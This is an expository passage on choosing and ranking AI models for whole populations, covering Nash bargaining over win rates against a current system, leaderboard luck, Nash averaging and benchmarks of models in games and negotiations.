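Unlike someone who can try several models, a hospital that has to buy one assistant for all its patients needs an overall winner. So does a developer replacing one version of a chatbot with another for every user.

In these cases the current system can serve as the disagreement point, although that may preserve old advantages. A win rate of 50% against that system means a group is as likely to prefer the old model as the new one. Nash's rule would therefore subtract 0.50 from each group's win rate before multiplying. With M as the current system, K's product is 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045 and L's is zero, because L is no improvement for group 1. But a win rate measures how often people prefer a model, not by how much, so a model could win 90% of votes by being slightly better each time.

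The buyer should also collect new votes before deciding. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top score on a leaderboard probably reflects some luck, so it overstates how well the model will do. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many test tasks.

A regulator deciding whether to permit a model could require a minimum standard for each group without ranking the model against others. It couldn't base that standard on win rates, because a model can have a high win rate even when all the models are poor. It would need a measure such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

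### Nash averaging is something else

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, which is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. They imagine a game in which two players each pick an agent, such as a Go program, and the payoff depends on how often one agent beats the other. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash averaging scores each agent by its expected payoff against an opponent drawn from such an equilibrium.

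Nash averaging is meant to stop redundant agents from affecting the scores. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second copy of rock raises paper's average win rate, although the game has no new move. The equilibrium splits rock's probability of 1/3 between the two copies, so every score stays at zero. Maximal lotteries rely on the same kind of equilibrium. No agent can score above zero against the equilibrium, so an evaluator couldn't multiply groups' Nash averages without choosing a baseline other than zero.

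*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests language models in simple games and uses both of Nash's ideas. One measure multiplies the players' gains over their lowest payoffs in the game, and another checks whether the models play a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the product is largest when both players cooperate, but the equilibrium is for both to defect.

The bargaining product fits some leaderboards well. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language models that negotiate sales, and a failed deal counts as zero for both buyer and seller. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first whether models were ranked by the product, the sum or the lower of the two sides' gains. The choice of measure changed the order only between models that were nearly tied.
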